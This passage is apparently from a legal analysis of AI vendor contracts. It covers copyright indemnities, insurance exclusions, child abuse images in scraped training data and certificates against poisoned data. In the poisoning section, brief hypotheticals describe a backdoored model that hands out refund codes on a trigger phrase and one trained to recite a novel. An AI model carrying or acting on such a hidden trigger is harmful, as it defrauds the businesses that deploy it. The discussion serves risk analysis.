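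The difference may matter less than it seems. Authors have sued developers over training because the developers copied their work. A customer that only sends questions to a model has copied no training data, so the extra promise probably costs Google and Anthropic little.

| | Microsoft | Google Cloud | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about output | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claims about training data | Outside the output commitment | Yes, in a separate indemnity | Not named | Yes, in the same indemnity |
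| Products | Paid Copilots and Azure OpenAI, but not early access previews | Listed paid services running Google's own closed models, but not previews | The API (the interface for building products on its models) and ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare, but not beta services | Paid use under the commercial terms |
| What the customer must do | Keep the filters on; on Azure, also test the application and keep a report | Keep the filters and citation tools on; have rights to its own data | Use the relevant filters and citation tools; have rights to its inputs and fine-tuning files | Follow the terms; have rights to its inputs |
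| Main exclusions | Modified output, knowing infringement, trademarks | Modified output, knowing infringement, use after a complaint, trademarks | Modified or combined output, knowing infringement, trademarks | The part of a claim due to the customer's changes, combinations or data; knowing infringement; trademarks; patents |
| Cap on the indemnity | Promises to pay adverse judgments | None in the standard agreement | None | None |
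| What the customer indemnifies in return | Set by its main agreement with Microsoft | Its own materials and prohibited uses | Its inputs, outputs and applications, and prohibited uses | Its inputs and other data, and prohibited uses |

The Google entry on what customers owe in return follows a version of the contract for American government buyers, published by the reseller Carahsoft.

None of these indemnities is a warranty that the training data doesn't infringe anyone's rights. Anthropic expressly disclaims any warranty of non-infringement. The only warranty about data in its commercial terms is the customer's promise that it has the rights to everything it submits.

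### How customers lose the protection

A customer can lose the indemnity by editing the output. Google covers only "unmodified" output, and Microsoft also excludes modifications. OpenAI's exclusion applies if anyone modified the output or used it in combination with another company's products. A supermarket whose employee rewrites a clumsy recipe before publishing it may therefore lose the indemnity for that recipe, even though providers tell customers to check output before relying on it. Anthropic's exclusion is narrower because it applies only "to the extent" that the claim arises from the customer's changes. If the infringing sentence was in the original output, Anthropic should still defend the supermarket.

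Microsoft's indemnity places the most conditions on customers who build their own applications on Azure OpenAI. The application must include a standing instruction to the model to avoid infringing copyright. The customer must test whether the application reproduces other people's content, fix any significant problem, and keep a report to show Microsoft if a claim arises. An application that writes open-ended text must also run one filter that blocks protected material and another that blocks users' attempts to bypass the model's restrictions. If someone sues, the customer must prove that it did all this. Berry (2025), of the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft, expected few customers to meet the conditions. These requirements don't apply to Microsoft's ready-made Copilots because their safety systems are fixed.

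Some Azure customers let the filter check text after delivery, so that answers appear faster. Microsoft's commitment doesn't cover answers that the filter later flags as protected text, which are the ones most likely to bring a lawsuit.

Coverage also depends on which model or plan the customer uses. Google's Model Garden, a catalogue of more than 200 models, includes models from other companies and open models that anyone may download. Google's indemnity excludes models offered under separate terms, even when they run on Google's computers. In April 2026, Google Cloud's list of qualifying services included generally available versions of Gemini, Imagen, Veo and a few other Google models. OpenAI's output indemnity names ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare but appears to leave out ChatGPT Business.

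Microsoft's terms for Copilot Studio, a tool for building custom assistants, show how hard these limits can be to track. According to SAMexpert, a software licensing consultancy, Microsoft removed a paragraph about the copyright commitment from its product terms without mentioning the removal in its description of the changes. The commitment still applied to Copilot Studio under another document, but a customer who connected an outside model lost the protection for that model's output unless the model ran in Azure OpenAI and met the Azure conditions. OpenAI's agreement gives customers more protection against changes, because OpenAI may not materially reduce the output indemnity without the customer's written consent. Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively.

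Even a customer with a valid indemnity can lose access to the product. If an infringement claim looks likely, OpenAI may obtain a licence or alter the service. If neither is practicable, it may end the contract and refund any unused prepayment, and the supermarket would have to rebuild its assistant on another model at its own expense.

### A lawsuit after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Suppose the supermarket pays a provider $300,000 a year to use its model and fine-tunes it on 20,000 of the supermarket's own recipe cards. The supermarket also switches off a filter that blocks text matching published books, because shoppers complained about missing answers. A cookbook publisher then sues the supermarket for $2 million over passages in the assistant's answers.

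If the provider is Google, the supermarket must pay the $2 million itself. Google's output indemnity expressly covers a Google model that a customer has fine-tuned, provided that the customer had the necessary rights to the data. The supermarket meets that condition because it wrote the recipe cards. But the indemnity does not cover output where the customer disabled a filter that Google supplied to help it use output responsibly, as the supermarket did. The supermarket might be able to show that the filter would have missed these passages anyway, but the exclusion applies whether or not disabling the filter caused the infringement.

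OpenAI's terms lead to the same result for slightly different reasons. They mention fine-tuning files only to exclude customers who had no right to use them, which implies that other fine-tuning customers keep the indemnity. OpenAI could point to an exclusion in its main agreement for services that someone other than OpenAI has modified, but the service terms prevail if the two conflict. The supermarket still loses, because it disabled a "relevant" filter.

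The word "relevant", which appears in OpenAI's exclusion but not in Google's, could help the supermarket in a different case. Suppose it had switched off only a filter for violent content, so that the assistant could explain how to butcher a pig. That filter has nothing to do with copyright, so the supermarket could fairly argue that OpenAI's exclusion doesn't apply.

| What the supermarket did | Google Cloud | OpenAI |
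|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on its own cards and left all filters on | Google pays | OpenAI probably pays |
| Fine-tuned on cards that its staff had copied from cookbooks | Supermarket pays | Supermarket pays |
| Switched off the filter for published text | Supermarket pays | Supermarket pays |
| Switched off only the violence filter | Supermarket probably pays | Open to argument |

Under Anthropic's wording, the supermarket and the provider would share the loss. The wording has no specific exclusion for disabled filters, but it excludes a claim to the extent that the claim arises from the customer's modifications or data. If a quarter of the damages were due to the fine-tuning, the supermarket would bear $500,000 and the provider $1.5 million. They would first have to work out which passages the model had learned from which data, and that could be expensive.

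The supermarket's bill under the OpenAI contract might exceed $2 million. Customers must indemnify OpenAI against claims related to "Customer Content", which the agreement defines to include output. If the publisher sued OpenAI over the same passages, OpenAI could try to recover its losses from the supermarket, and the agreement sets no cap on that obligation either.

### Customers with no indemnity

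Consumers have much less protection. Anthropic's consumer terms, quoted in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026), provide the service at the user's own risk and cap Anthropic's liability at the greater of $100 and the amount the user paid. Google's consumer cap is the greater of $200 and twelve months' fees, according to a clause reproduced by the terms-tracking site ConductAtlas. Neither company promises to defend consumers if a publisher sues over something the chatbot wrote.

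Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, normally come with no indemnity. Many are released under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, with the same "as is" terms as the datasets discussed earlier. Meta's Llama licences also require users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the model. Apache 2.0 allows a company that redistributes a model to sell its own warranty or indemnity at its own risk. A customer who wants an indemnity for an open-weight model therefore needs to find a hosting company willing to offer one.

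Surveys suggest that the four large providers are more generous than the rest of the market. For *Private Ordering and Generative AI*, Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues (2024) collected terms between January and March 2023 from providers of different sizes and countries, and from some companies that used their models. They found that providers presented themselves as neutral intermediaries, like search engines or social networks, although their models generate the content. The sample predates most of the indemnities compared above, so it is now mainly useful as history.

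Mack (2025), in *Strategies for Negotiating AI Vendor Contracts*, reports figures from TermScout, a company that rates commercial contracts. Only 33% of AI vendors offered an indemnity for infringement of other people's intellectual property, compared with 58% of all online software vendors. Mack doesn't say how many AI contracts TermScout reviewed or how it chose them, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The article says liability caps are common but gives no percentage. It also reports that 17% of AI vendors warranted that their product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of online software vendors.

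The gap matters because many businesses buy AI from a smaller firm that has built its product on a large provider's model. Suppose the supermarket buys its cooking assistant from a ten-person start-up that uses Claude. Anthropic's indemnity covers the start-up and its personnel, but not the start-up's customers. If the start-up is among the two-thirds of vendors that offer no indemnity, the supermarket has no claim against anyone, even though Anthropic's indemnity to the start-up is uncapped. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) advises customers to make such a vendor accept responsibility for the models it builds on.

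Treude examined 14 documents governing nine coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. Treude chose the tools from an earlier survey of 90 coding assistants, keeping those whose terms were publicly available. Two researchers independently classified clauses on ownership, liability, data and permitted use, and discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed. All nine providers left users responsible for checking the output and obeying the law. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains also required users to indemnify them. The JetBrains clause covers claims about the output itself, so a programmer could owe JetBrains money over code that the JetBrains assistant wrote.

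The study compares providers using Anthropic's consumer terms, which have the $100 cap, and not its commercial terms, which have the uncapped indemnity. The comparison would therefore mislead a company deciding which tool to buy. Treude also observes that the terms treat whatever an autonomous agent does as the user's own use of the service, however little the user supervised it. That observation applies more widely than the comparison does.

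### Poisoned and hazardous training data

The scope of these indemnities depends on a few words. Anthropic covers claims that the service or its output "violates any third-party intellectual property right". Google's wording is "infringes a third party's Intellectual Property Rights", and OpenAI's is almost the same. Microsoft says its commitment does not extend to "other causes of action that are not related to IP rights".

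These words exclude most harm from poisoned data. Suppose an attacker plants web pages that teach the model to hand out refund codes whenever a shopper types a certain phrase, and the supermarket loses $4 million. Nobody has accused the supermarket of infringement, and the loss is its own, so none of the four indemnities applies.

The supermarket might also argue that a poisoned model breaches OpenAI's warranty that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. Unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted wilfully, the contract would cap its liability at twelve months' fees ($300,000, or 7.5% of the loss) and exclude lost profits. Anthropic gives no comparable warranty. It supplies the service "as is" and applies the same fee cap to negligence.

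An indemnity could cover one kind of poisoning. An attacker might train a model to recite a copyrighted novel in response to a harmless question. If the novelist then sued the supermarket, the claim would be about intellectual property, and the indemnity's scope does not depend on why the output infringes. The exclusions would still apply, but an innocent customer that had kept its filters on should have a good case for coverage.

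When training data is hazardous, the customer can end up having to indemnify the developer. Suppose a shopper gets the cooking assistant to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, using knowledge that the model gained from lawfully licensed virology papers. People who fall ill sue both the supermarket and the developer. The developer's indemnity does not cover the supermarket because a claim for injury is not an intellectual property claim. If the developer is Anthropic, the supermarket must also indemnify Anthropic, whose terms make customers responsible for claims related to their users' breaches of the usage policy, and the policy forbids such uses. Neither side's indemnity has a cap, so a supermarket paying $300,000 a year could owe far more than that because of data it never saw.

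The supermarket would have a partial defence. An Anthropic customer owes nothing to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of law, wilful misconduct or breach of contract. The supermarket could argue that the injured people's complaint was about how Anthropic had trained and tested its model. It is less clear whether ordinary negligence counts as a violation of law under this clause.

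The indemnities do not cover every case of missing rights. The rights listed in OpenAI's agreement include copyrights, patents, trademarks and trade secrets, but not privacy. If the assistant reveals the baker's home address because it was in the training data, the indemnity does not cover the baker's privacy claim, though it could cover a claim by the baker over a copied recipe article.

### What insurers exclude

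Ordinary business insurance may not pay for the claims that providers leave out, because insurers have started to exclude generative AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest applies to general liability policies, which businesses buy to cover injuries and damage to other people. It removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI. That last category includes defamation, some invasions of privacy, and copyright infringement in advertisements. A narrower version excludes only this category.

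W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an exclusion that goes beyond generative AI. In policies that insure company directors and professional mistakes, it removes cover for claims based on almost any use, development or deployment of AI. Each insurer can choose whether to add such exclusions, so two companies with similar-looking policies could have very different cover.

Under the broad Verisk exclusion, the supermarket would have no general liability cover for claims by the people the pathogen made ill, and its provider would not indemnify it either. The narrower exclusion would leave the bodily injury cover in place, but the policy might still exclude liability that the supermarket took on by contract, such as its indemnity to Anthropic.

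Some insurers sell separate policies for AI. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI systems that perform badly. A specialist insurer has a reason to examine the model before setting a price, which would reduce Shavell's worry about insurers that cannot observe how much care their customers take. But insurers can test a model's error rate much more easily than they can find a poisoned page among the billions in its training data.

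*Updating the Boilerplate* recommends that customers require AI vendors to carry insurance for professional mistakes, cyberattacks and media claims, and to name the customer on the policies. This coverage could help a customer whose vendor has few assets. The customer should read the exclusions as well as the certificate, because a vendor can carry all three policies and still be uninsured for its AI product.

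### Do indemnities make developers clean their data?

By Shavell's reasoning, a developer has a reason to prevent infringing output if it must pay for the loss that output causes and can afford to. The supermarket cannot inspect the training data, so making it bear the loss would do little to improve the data.

An indemnity for output gives a developer a reason to prevent infringing output, but filtering the output can cost less than tracing the rights in the training data. Suppose a developer expects to pay $10 million in claims over copied text. Tracing the rights would cost $5 million and prevent all the claims, while a filter would cost $1 million and prevent 90% of them. The developer buys the filter. Tracing the rights would now save only the remaining $1 million in claims, so the indemnity gives the developer no reason to spend $5 million on it. The conditions in the contracts fit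 this pattern, since they mostly require customers to use filters.

Anthropic's indemnity was also poor evidence that its training data was clean. According to Proskauer's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*, the company announced the indemnity in December 2023 and included training data from the start. At that time it still held the millions of pirated books that later led to the $1.5 billion settlement. The indemnity cost Anthropic little to offer because authors were always more likely to sue Anthropic than to sue its customers. The threat of direct lawsuits gives a developer a stronger reason to clean its data than the indemnity does.

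Adobe offers better support for the view that indemnities and clean data go together. It trained Firefly mainly on licensed stock pictures and out-of-copyright works, and it advertises both the data and the indemnity to business customers. But Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5% of Firefly's training images were AI-generated pictures that contributors had uploaded to Adobe's stock library. Some came from Midjourney, which artists have sued over its training data. Adobe also faces the lawsuits over SlimLM, a separate model unconnected to Adobe's promise about Firefly.

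It is hard to tell whether indemnities discourage customers from asking about training data. A buyer with an uncapped indemnity has less to gain from asking where the data came from, and the contract gives it no right to an answer. Asking could also be risky, because OpenAI and Google withdraw the indemnity from a customer that knew, or should have known, that particular output was likely to infringe. A customer that learns its provider trained on a pirated cookbook will find it harder to claim it didn't know when the assistant repeats a page. But the words "should have known" also make it risky to ignore obvious warnings. Microsoft's testing requirement gives customers a reason to examine output, though not the data behind it.

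Customers still need to ask about poisoned and hazardous data, since they keep nearly all of that risk. *Updating the Boilerplate* suggests that customers seek a right to audit the provider's data practices and a warranty that the product contains no "known vulnerabilities", such as malicious code. That wording may not cover poisoned data. Even if it does, "known" limits the warranty to what the provider knows, so a provider that has never looked for poisoned data could truthfully give it.

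## Child sexual abuse images in web-scraped data

Unlike a business that buys access to a model, a developer that scrapes the web usually has no contract with a supplier, and the owners of the scraped sites have made no warranties about their pages. If a site's terms of use bind the crawler's operator, they probably restrict what the operator may do and disclaim liability for the content. So when scraped data contains child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is a crime to possess in most countries, the developer has no warranty to enforce against the sites it came from.

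### A dataset made of links

In 2022 the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, an index for training AI models. Each of its 5.85 billion entries pairs the address of an image on the public web with the text that accompanied it. According to LAION (2023), the links came from the free web index Common Crawl, and LAION filtered them for illegal content before release. The index contained no images, so a developer who wanted to train on it had to run a program that followed the links and saved whatever it found.

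This arrangement put the images on developers' computers and kept them out of the files that LAION distributed. In a legal disclaimer, LAION (2024) says that it has never distributed images and denies responsibility for the content its links lead to. LAION also strongly advised against using the data in industry or in finished products, but it released the index under a Creative Commons attribution licence, which permits commercial use. Companies did use the data. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) notes that Google confirmed using it for the first version of Imagen, its image generator.

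LAION's filters missed some illegal material. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* announced that the dataset included hundreds of known abuse images, and that developers had used it to train Stable Diffusion and other popular image generators. By LAION's count, the full report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), identified 1,008 working links to confirmed or likely abuse images, or about one in every 5.8 million entries.

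LAION withdrew the dataset on the day of the report and urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. It complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg only a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months.

LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. It cleaned the index without opening any suspect images. In early 2023 it had computed a hash (a short fingerprint calculated from a file) for every image, to guard against anyone altering the content behind a link. For the cleanup, the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection supplied about 16 million hashes of known abuse material, and Thiel supplied about 3,000 more. LAION compared these with its own hashes and removed 2,236 matching links.

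LAION calls this figure a strict upper bound because many of the links were probably dead by then. But it covers only images that those organisations had already catalogued, and the type of hash LAION mainly used changes completely if someone resizes or re-saves a picture. The comparison could therefore have missed new abuse images and altered copies of known ones. LAION partly allowed for this by also removing about 65 million entries that its software had scored as very likely unsafe and that contained suspicious keywords. A stricter version of Re-LAION leaves out about 176 million entries.

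### What earlier downloaders had to do

The old dataset's licence did not require users to delete or update their copies, so LAION could only "urge" them to move to the new version. Re-LAION's Apache 2.0 licence does not require deletion or updates either. People who want Re-LAION must now accept that they may encounter disturbing content. They must also state their affiliation, so LAION should at least know whom to contact if it has to withdraw the data again.

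The dead links matter more to these earlier users than LAION's account suggests. LAION estimates that 1,228 of the 2,236 links no longer worked when Thiel checked them. A laboratory that downloaded the images in 2022 may have saved some of them before the links stopped working, and its copies were not deleted when the websites removed the originals.

Such a laboratory had legal duties regardless of its licence. Knowingly possessing these images is a federal crime in the United States. Before the Stanford report, a laboratory could truthfully say that it did not know it had them. Afterwards, if it kept every image and avoided checking, a court might have treated its deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The law gives a defence to someone who has fewer than three such images and promptly destroys or reports them, but a full download of LAION-5B could have contained hundreds. In Europe, after a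 discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION stated in its withdrawal notice that Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation required immediate deletion.

For the first eight months, the cleaned index, Re-LAION, did not exist, so a laboratory could comply safely only by deleting everything. After that, it could compare its copy with Re-LAION and delete whatever Re-LAION lacked. LAION argues that publishing this comparison is safe because the few illegal links are hidden among tens of millions of harmless ones, so the list of removals cannot guide anyone to abuse images.

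Models trained on the images were harder to deal with. Stanford recommended that developers stop distributing image generators trained on LAION-5B "where feasible". PetaPixel reported in September 2024 that Runway, a company that had worked with Stability AI on Stable Diffusion, had removed version 1.5 of the model from Hugging Face. As with Books3, the removal did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

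### The update duty in The Stack

BigCode, a project whose dataset curators came from the software company ServiceNow and from Hugging Face, had anticipated a similar problem with source code. In 2022 it released The Stack, a collection of programs copied from GitHub, and let programmers ask for the removal of their work. Removing a file from the next version would have achieved little if everyone kept training on the old one. The terms of use for BigCode's *The Stack* therefore include two promises by the downloader:

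- to update its own copy to the most recent version that the maintainers describe as usable;
- to include the same terms, and require users to accept them, if it shares the dataset with anyone else.

The second promise is a flow-down clause, so on paper the duty to update applies to every copy. Downloaders must also log in and share an email address, and BigCode committed to emailing them when the usable version changed. At the time, BigCode planned to update the dataset every three months. If it could no longer maintain the dataset, it intended to stop distributing it and tighten the terms, including those for training new language models.

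If LAION-5B had come with these terms, LAION could have emailed its users in December 2023 and told them that keeping the old version was a breach. LAION would still have needed a separate duty to delete, since a duty to move to the latest usable version helps little while no usable version exists.

Enforcing the duty would also have been hard. BigCode cannot see what is on a downloader's computers. It loses no money when a downloader keeps an old copy, so it would probably have to ask a court for an order rather than damages. A programmer who asked for removal is not a party to the terms and normally can't enforce them. The flow-down clause also relies on people who share the dataset to pass the terms on, and Jewitt and colleagues found that most licence terms with heavier obligations disappear between a dataset and an application.

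The terms don't mention models trained on an old version. In *Queries for the latest usable version* (kiyono), a user asked whether existing language models would have to be retrained from scratch whenever a new version came out. The question has no reply. Since the promise is to update "your own version of The Stack", the natural reading is that a finished model can stay as it is. That may be a tolerable compromise for a programmer who has changed their mind about sharing code, but it would be much less acceptable for a child in an abuse image.

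The duty to update seems to have disappeared from the newest version. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* describes a dataset collected from 224 million code repositories and published in 2026 under a licence that requires attribution. Programmers can still opt out, and Hugging Face removes their repositories before each new release, but the dataset's documentation does not require people who downloaded an earlier release to update their copies.

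### Amazon's million reports

In 2025, Amazon scanned billions of publicly available items before training and detected 1,098,047 images and videos that might show child sexual abuse. It removed them and reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports.

Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (January 2026) revealed that child safety officials were unhappy with Amazon's reports. A fuller version of the story, The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material*, quotes Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting line. She said Amazon had provided almost nothing about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. NCMEC therefore could not get the images taken down, and the police could not use the reports to look for offenders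 or children in danger. An Amazon spokesperson replied that the data came from external sources and that, because of how the company obtained it, Amazon did not have the details needed for a useful report. Other AI companies had sent only a handful of reports, but with more information about the source.

The reports also misled the public. NCMEC's form has a single box marked "Generative AI", so Amazon's reports of real photographs in training data were marked the same way as reports of AI-generated images. Journalists and senators took the resulting jump in numbers as a surge in AI-generated abuse images. The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn criticised NCMEC and Amazon for this. She calculated in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that at least 78% of the AI-related reports in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated material. NCMEC told her that Amazon's reports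 had not included the file or its hash.

Amazon (2026) wrote in an April letter to Senator Chuck Grassley that human reviewers had confirmed 4,376 of the reported items and found the other 99.60% to be false alarms. Amazon withdrew those 1,093,671 reports. It gave NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed images "where available" and promised more detailed reports in future. The letter doesn't state how many addresses were available. Amazon conducted the review itself, and the scan looked only for known images, so the data may contain many more than 4,376 abuse images.

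The false alarms arose because Amazon deliberately set a low threshold for how closely an image had to match a known one, to avoid missing anything. This is sensible when the only purpose is to clean a dataset, because losing a million harmless pictures out of billions barely affects a developer. LAION discarded 65 million entries for the same reason. A low threshold makes much less sense for reports to a clearing house, which has to deal with each one. Only Amazon could sort the real matches from the false ones, because NCMEC had received neither the files nor their hashes. On Calabresi's reasoning, Amazon should have been responsible for the checking from the start.

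Keeping the web addresses would also have taken little effort. A crawler needs an image's address to fetch it, so its operator only has to save one more line of text. LAION-5B consisted of such addresses. If Amazon instead received the files from another company that had discarded the addresses, a purchase contract could have required that company to keep the addresses and hand them over in a provenance file like the one Terms.Law proposes. Amazon has not explained why it lacked the addresses in January but had at least some of them by April.

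A developer with no supplier can still obtain a promise from a company that scans data. Thorn, a non-profit that provides detection tools, told Bloomberg that some of the biggest AI companies had asked for help cleaning their datasets. A scanning firm could reasonably warrant that it had compared every file with a named list of hashes on a given date, but it could not honestly warrant that the dataset was clean, because the lists cover only images that somebody has already found.

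### Images collected to order

OpenAI did have a supplier in 2022, when it asked the labelling firm Sama to collect harmful images. Perrigo (2023) described the arrangement in the TIME magazine article *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. Sama, based in San Francisco, was already paying about three dozen workers in Kenya to label descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse for OpenAI, under three contracts worth about $200,000. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter for ChatGPT.

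In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot project to collect sexual and violent images. It delivered a sample of 1,400, for which OpenAI paid $787.50. A billing document seen by TIME listed some of the images as "C4", OpenAI's internal label for child sexual abuse.

The companies gave different accounts of what OpenAI had ordered. Sama said that its agreement did not mention illegal content, and that OpenAI sent additional instructions mentioning "some illegal categories" only after work began. OpenAI said it had never intended anyone to collect C4 images and blamed a miscommunication. It added that it had not opened the images, so it could not confirm whether any showed child abuse.

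The billing document suggests that Sama believed it had delivered such images, but it doesn't establish who asked for them. The agreement and the additional instructions would be better evidence, but neither is public. Sama ended the pilot, cancelled its other work for OpenAI eight months early, and dismissed staff who had not put the request through its approval process. Sama's explanation may be incomplete, since four employees told TIME that managers had also blamed the magazine's earlier article about Sama's work for Facebook.

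A clearer contract might have prevented the dispute. It could have included a term such as this:

> The supplier will not collect any image that is illegal to possess, whatever instructions it receives. If an instruction appears to require this, the supplier will stop work and notify both companies' lawyers.

This clause would also protect the workers, who would otherwise have to choose between disobeying a client and breaking the law. It works by stopping the images from being collected, so a promise by OpenAI to pay Sama's fines would have been a poor substitute.

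### Why a contract cannot move criminal guilt

A seller's warranty that a dataset contains no illegal images does not bind a prosecutor, just as LegalEase's promises could not bind Thomson Reuters. If the dataset does contain illegal images, the warranty gives the buyer no right to keep them.

The warranty may still help to show that the buyer did not know about the images, as a contractor's assurance can in a trade secrets case. It no longer helps once the buyer finds a match, because the buyer then knows about the image and has no excuse to keep the file.

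Courts also generally refuse to enforce an indemnity that covers someone's losses from their own deliberate crime, because it would weaken the punishment and might encourage the offence. In the English case *Askey v Golden Wine* (1948), a drinks dealer convicted over a dangerous cocktail could not recover the fines from the supplier because the judge held that a criminal punishment is personal to the offender. Courts are more lenient towards people who break a law without fault. In *Osman v J Ralph Moss* (1970), a motorist recovered a fine for driving uninsured because the motorist's brokers had wrongly given the impression that the insurance was good. Similarly, Delaware law lets a company cover a director's criminal fines only if the director acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to think the conduct unlawful.

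| What the developer did | Its likely criminal position | What a supplier's indemnity could do |
|---|---|---|
| Saved abuse images unknowingly, then reported and deleted them on discovery | Probably no offence, since it did not know | Could pay for lawyers, cleaning and retraining, if the wording covers these |
| Suspected the images were there and avoided looking | A court may treat this as knowledge | Doubtful |
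| Found the images and kept them without a legal reason | An offence | A court would probably refuse to enforce it |
| Ordered the images | An offence | None, and the purchase contract itself would be unenforceable |

Even in the first row, the usual indemnity against intellectual property claims would not cover investigations or the cost of removing illegal content, so a developer would need a specific promise to cover them.

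A US federal statute gives the children in these images more power than any of these contracts do. It lets victims sue people who commit certain child abuse image offences and claim at least $150,000 without proving the amount of their loss. Victims can sue a developer without being party to a contract with it, but they must show that it committed one of these offences, which normally means showing that it knew about the images.

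### What scanners and testers may do

American law requires online service providers to report apparent abuse material once they know about it, but does not require them to search for it. The law lets providers decide most of what a report contains, so Amazon could omit the source of its images. It also protects providers from most lawsuits and prosecutions that result from reporting the material and preserving the evidence, except in cases such as intentional misconduct. An AI laboratory that offers no online service may have neither the duty to report nor this protection.

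These rules can make scanning look risky, because a developer that finds abuse images has to act on them. The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a bill backed by Senator Cornyn, is meant to correct this incentive. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, write voluntary guidance on screening training data for known abuse images. Developers that followed the guidance would receive limited protection from liability. According to the summary in congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*, this means civil liability, so the bill would not protect developers from prosecution. It could make it harder for victims to sue a developer that followed the guidance but screened carelessly.

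A test that gets past a finished model's safeguards may create a new illegal image. The American protection for reporting does not clearly cover a company that deliberately generates such images to test its safeguards. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) explained that British developers, too, risked criminal liability for making or possessing the images, even during safety testing. The UK government argued in a memorandum to Parliament that without tests, developers could not tell when their safeguards failed.

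The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) offers a way round this. Since 29 June 2026, a British minister has had the power to create defences for people whom the government authorises to test technology. The defences can cover many offences, including making and possessing indecent photographs of children. The minister can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw it. A developer is protected only if regulations have created the defence and the developer has its own authorisation. A testing agreement with a customer would not give it the same protection.

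The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator designed or adapted to produce child abuse images, although this offence was not yet in force when the testing power took effect. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) states that the offence targets people who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. The offence should therefore not cover an ordinary model trained on LAION-5B, even if a few abuse images were among its billions of training examples.

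The testing defence fits models better than datasets because it covers tests of whether a technology could create prohibited material, and searching scraped photographs is not obviously such a test. A British developer that scans its training data would probably have to rely on older defences, such as having a legitimate reason to possess an image or needing to copy it to detect crime. Comparing hashes reduces the danger because nobody has to look at the pictures, but a developer that has already downloaded them still has the files. New rules from the regulator Ofcom would require large platforms to look for abuse images in what users post publicly, from February 2027 if Parliament approves (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). The rules would not apply to developers who later scrape the images.

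## Certificates that data has not been poisoned

A buyer who cannot find poisoned data may ask the supplier to certify that there is none. Comparing files with a list works for known abuse images because somebody has already catalogued them. Poisoned data is harder to catalogue, since an attacker can write new text for every attack and make it look ordinary.

Six security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand recommended certificates that data has not been poisoned in joint guidance of May 2025. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), one of the six, published the guidance for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

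### The wording of the certificates

The agencies advise buyers to "strongly consider" requiring suppliers of datasets and models to provide a formal certificate that their systems are "free from known compromised data". They also want curators to be able to certify, "to the best of their ability", that "at the time of publication, the dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material".

These certificates are attestations rather than warranties, because the agencies do not mention what a supplier owes if one is false. A buyer who wants a legal claim has to write the certificate into the purchase contract. If it arrives as a separate document, the supplier may cite the standard clause that makes the signed contract the whole agreement.

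"Known" presumably refers to what the supplier knows, though it could also mean data that security researchers have publicly identified as compromised. On the first reading it is a knowledge qualifier, and as usual with such qualifiers, a supplier that never checked the data can sign truthfully. A supplier that does test is at a disadvantage, because a bad result may prevent it from signing.

"Compromised" suggests that somebody tampered with data that was once sound. If the author of a web page wrote it from the start to mislead models, nobody tampered with it, and the supplier could argue that the certificate doesn't cover it. The buyer should define the word, or it will cause the same kind of argument as RSL's "no-malware" warranty.

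The phrase "to the best of their ability" requires less of curators who have fewer resources. A volunteer with no testing software and a company with a security team could both sign the certificate after doing very different amounts of work. The old Creative Commons wording, "after reasonable inquiry", at least made clear that the licensor had to check something.

A certificate that applies only "at the time of publication" doesn't cover later changes to the data. This matters most for datasets that consist of links, such as LAION's, because the pictures stay on websites that the curator doesn't control. The certificate also doesn't cover anything the curator learns after publication.

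| What happened | Is a certificate of no "known compromised data" true? | Is the curator's certificate true? |
|---|---|---|
| The curator knew of poisoned text and published anyway | No | No |
| An ordinary scan would have found the text, but the curator ran none | Yes | Open to argument |
| No available test would have found the text | Yes | Yes, on the natural reading |
| Someone changed a linked page after publication, and the curator did not notice | Yes | Yes |
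| The curator discovered the text a month after publication, then sold the dataset to a new buyer | No, if the curator signed it for the new buyer | Yes, if the curator had done its best before publication |

The curator's certificate promises far too much by covering "inaccurate" material as well as malicious material. Even one recipe with the wrong oven temperature would count as inaccurate. No curator of millions of web pages could honestly certify that they contain no mistakes, so the curator must rely almost entirely on the certificate's qualifier about ability.

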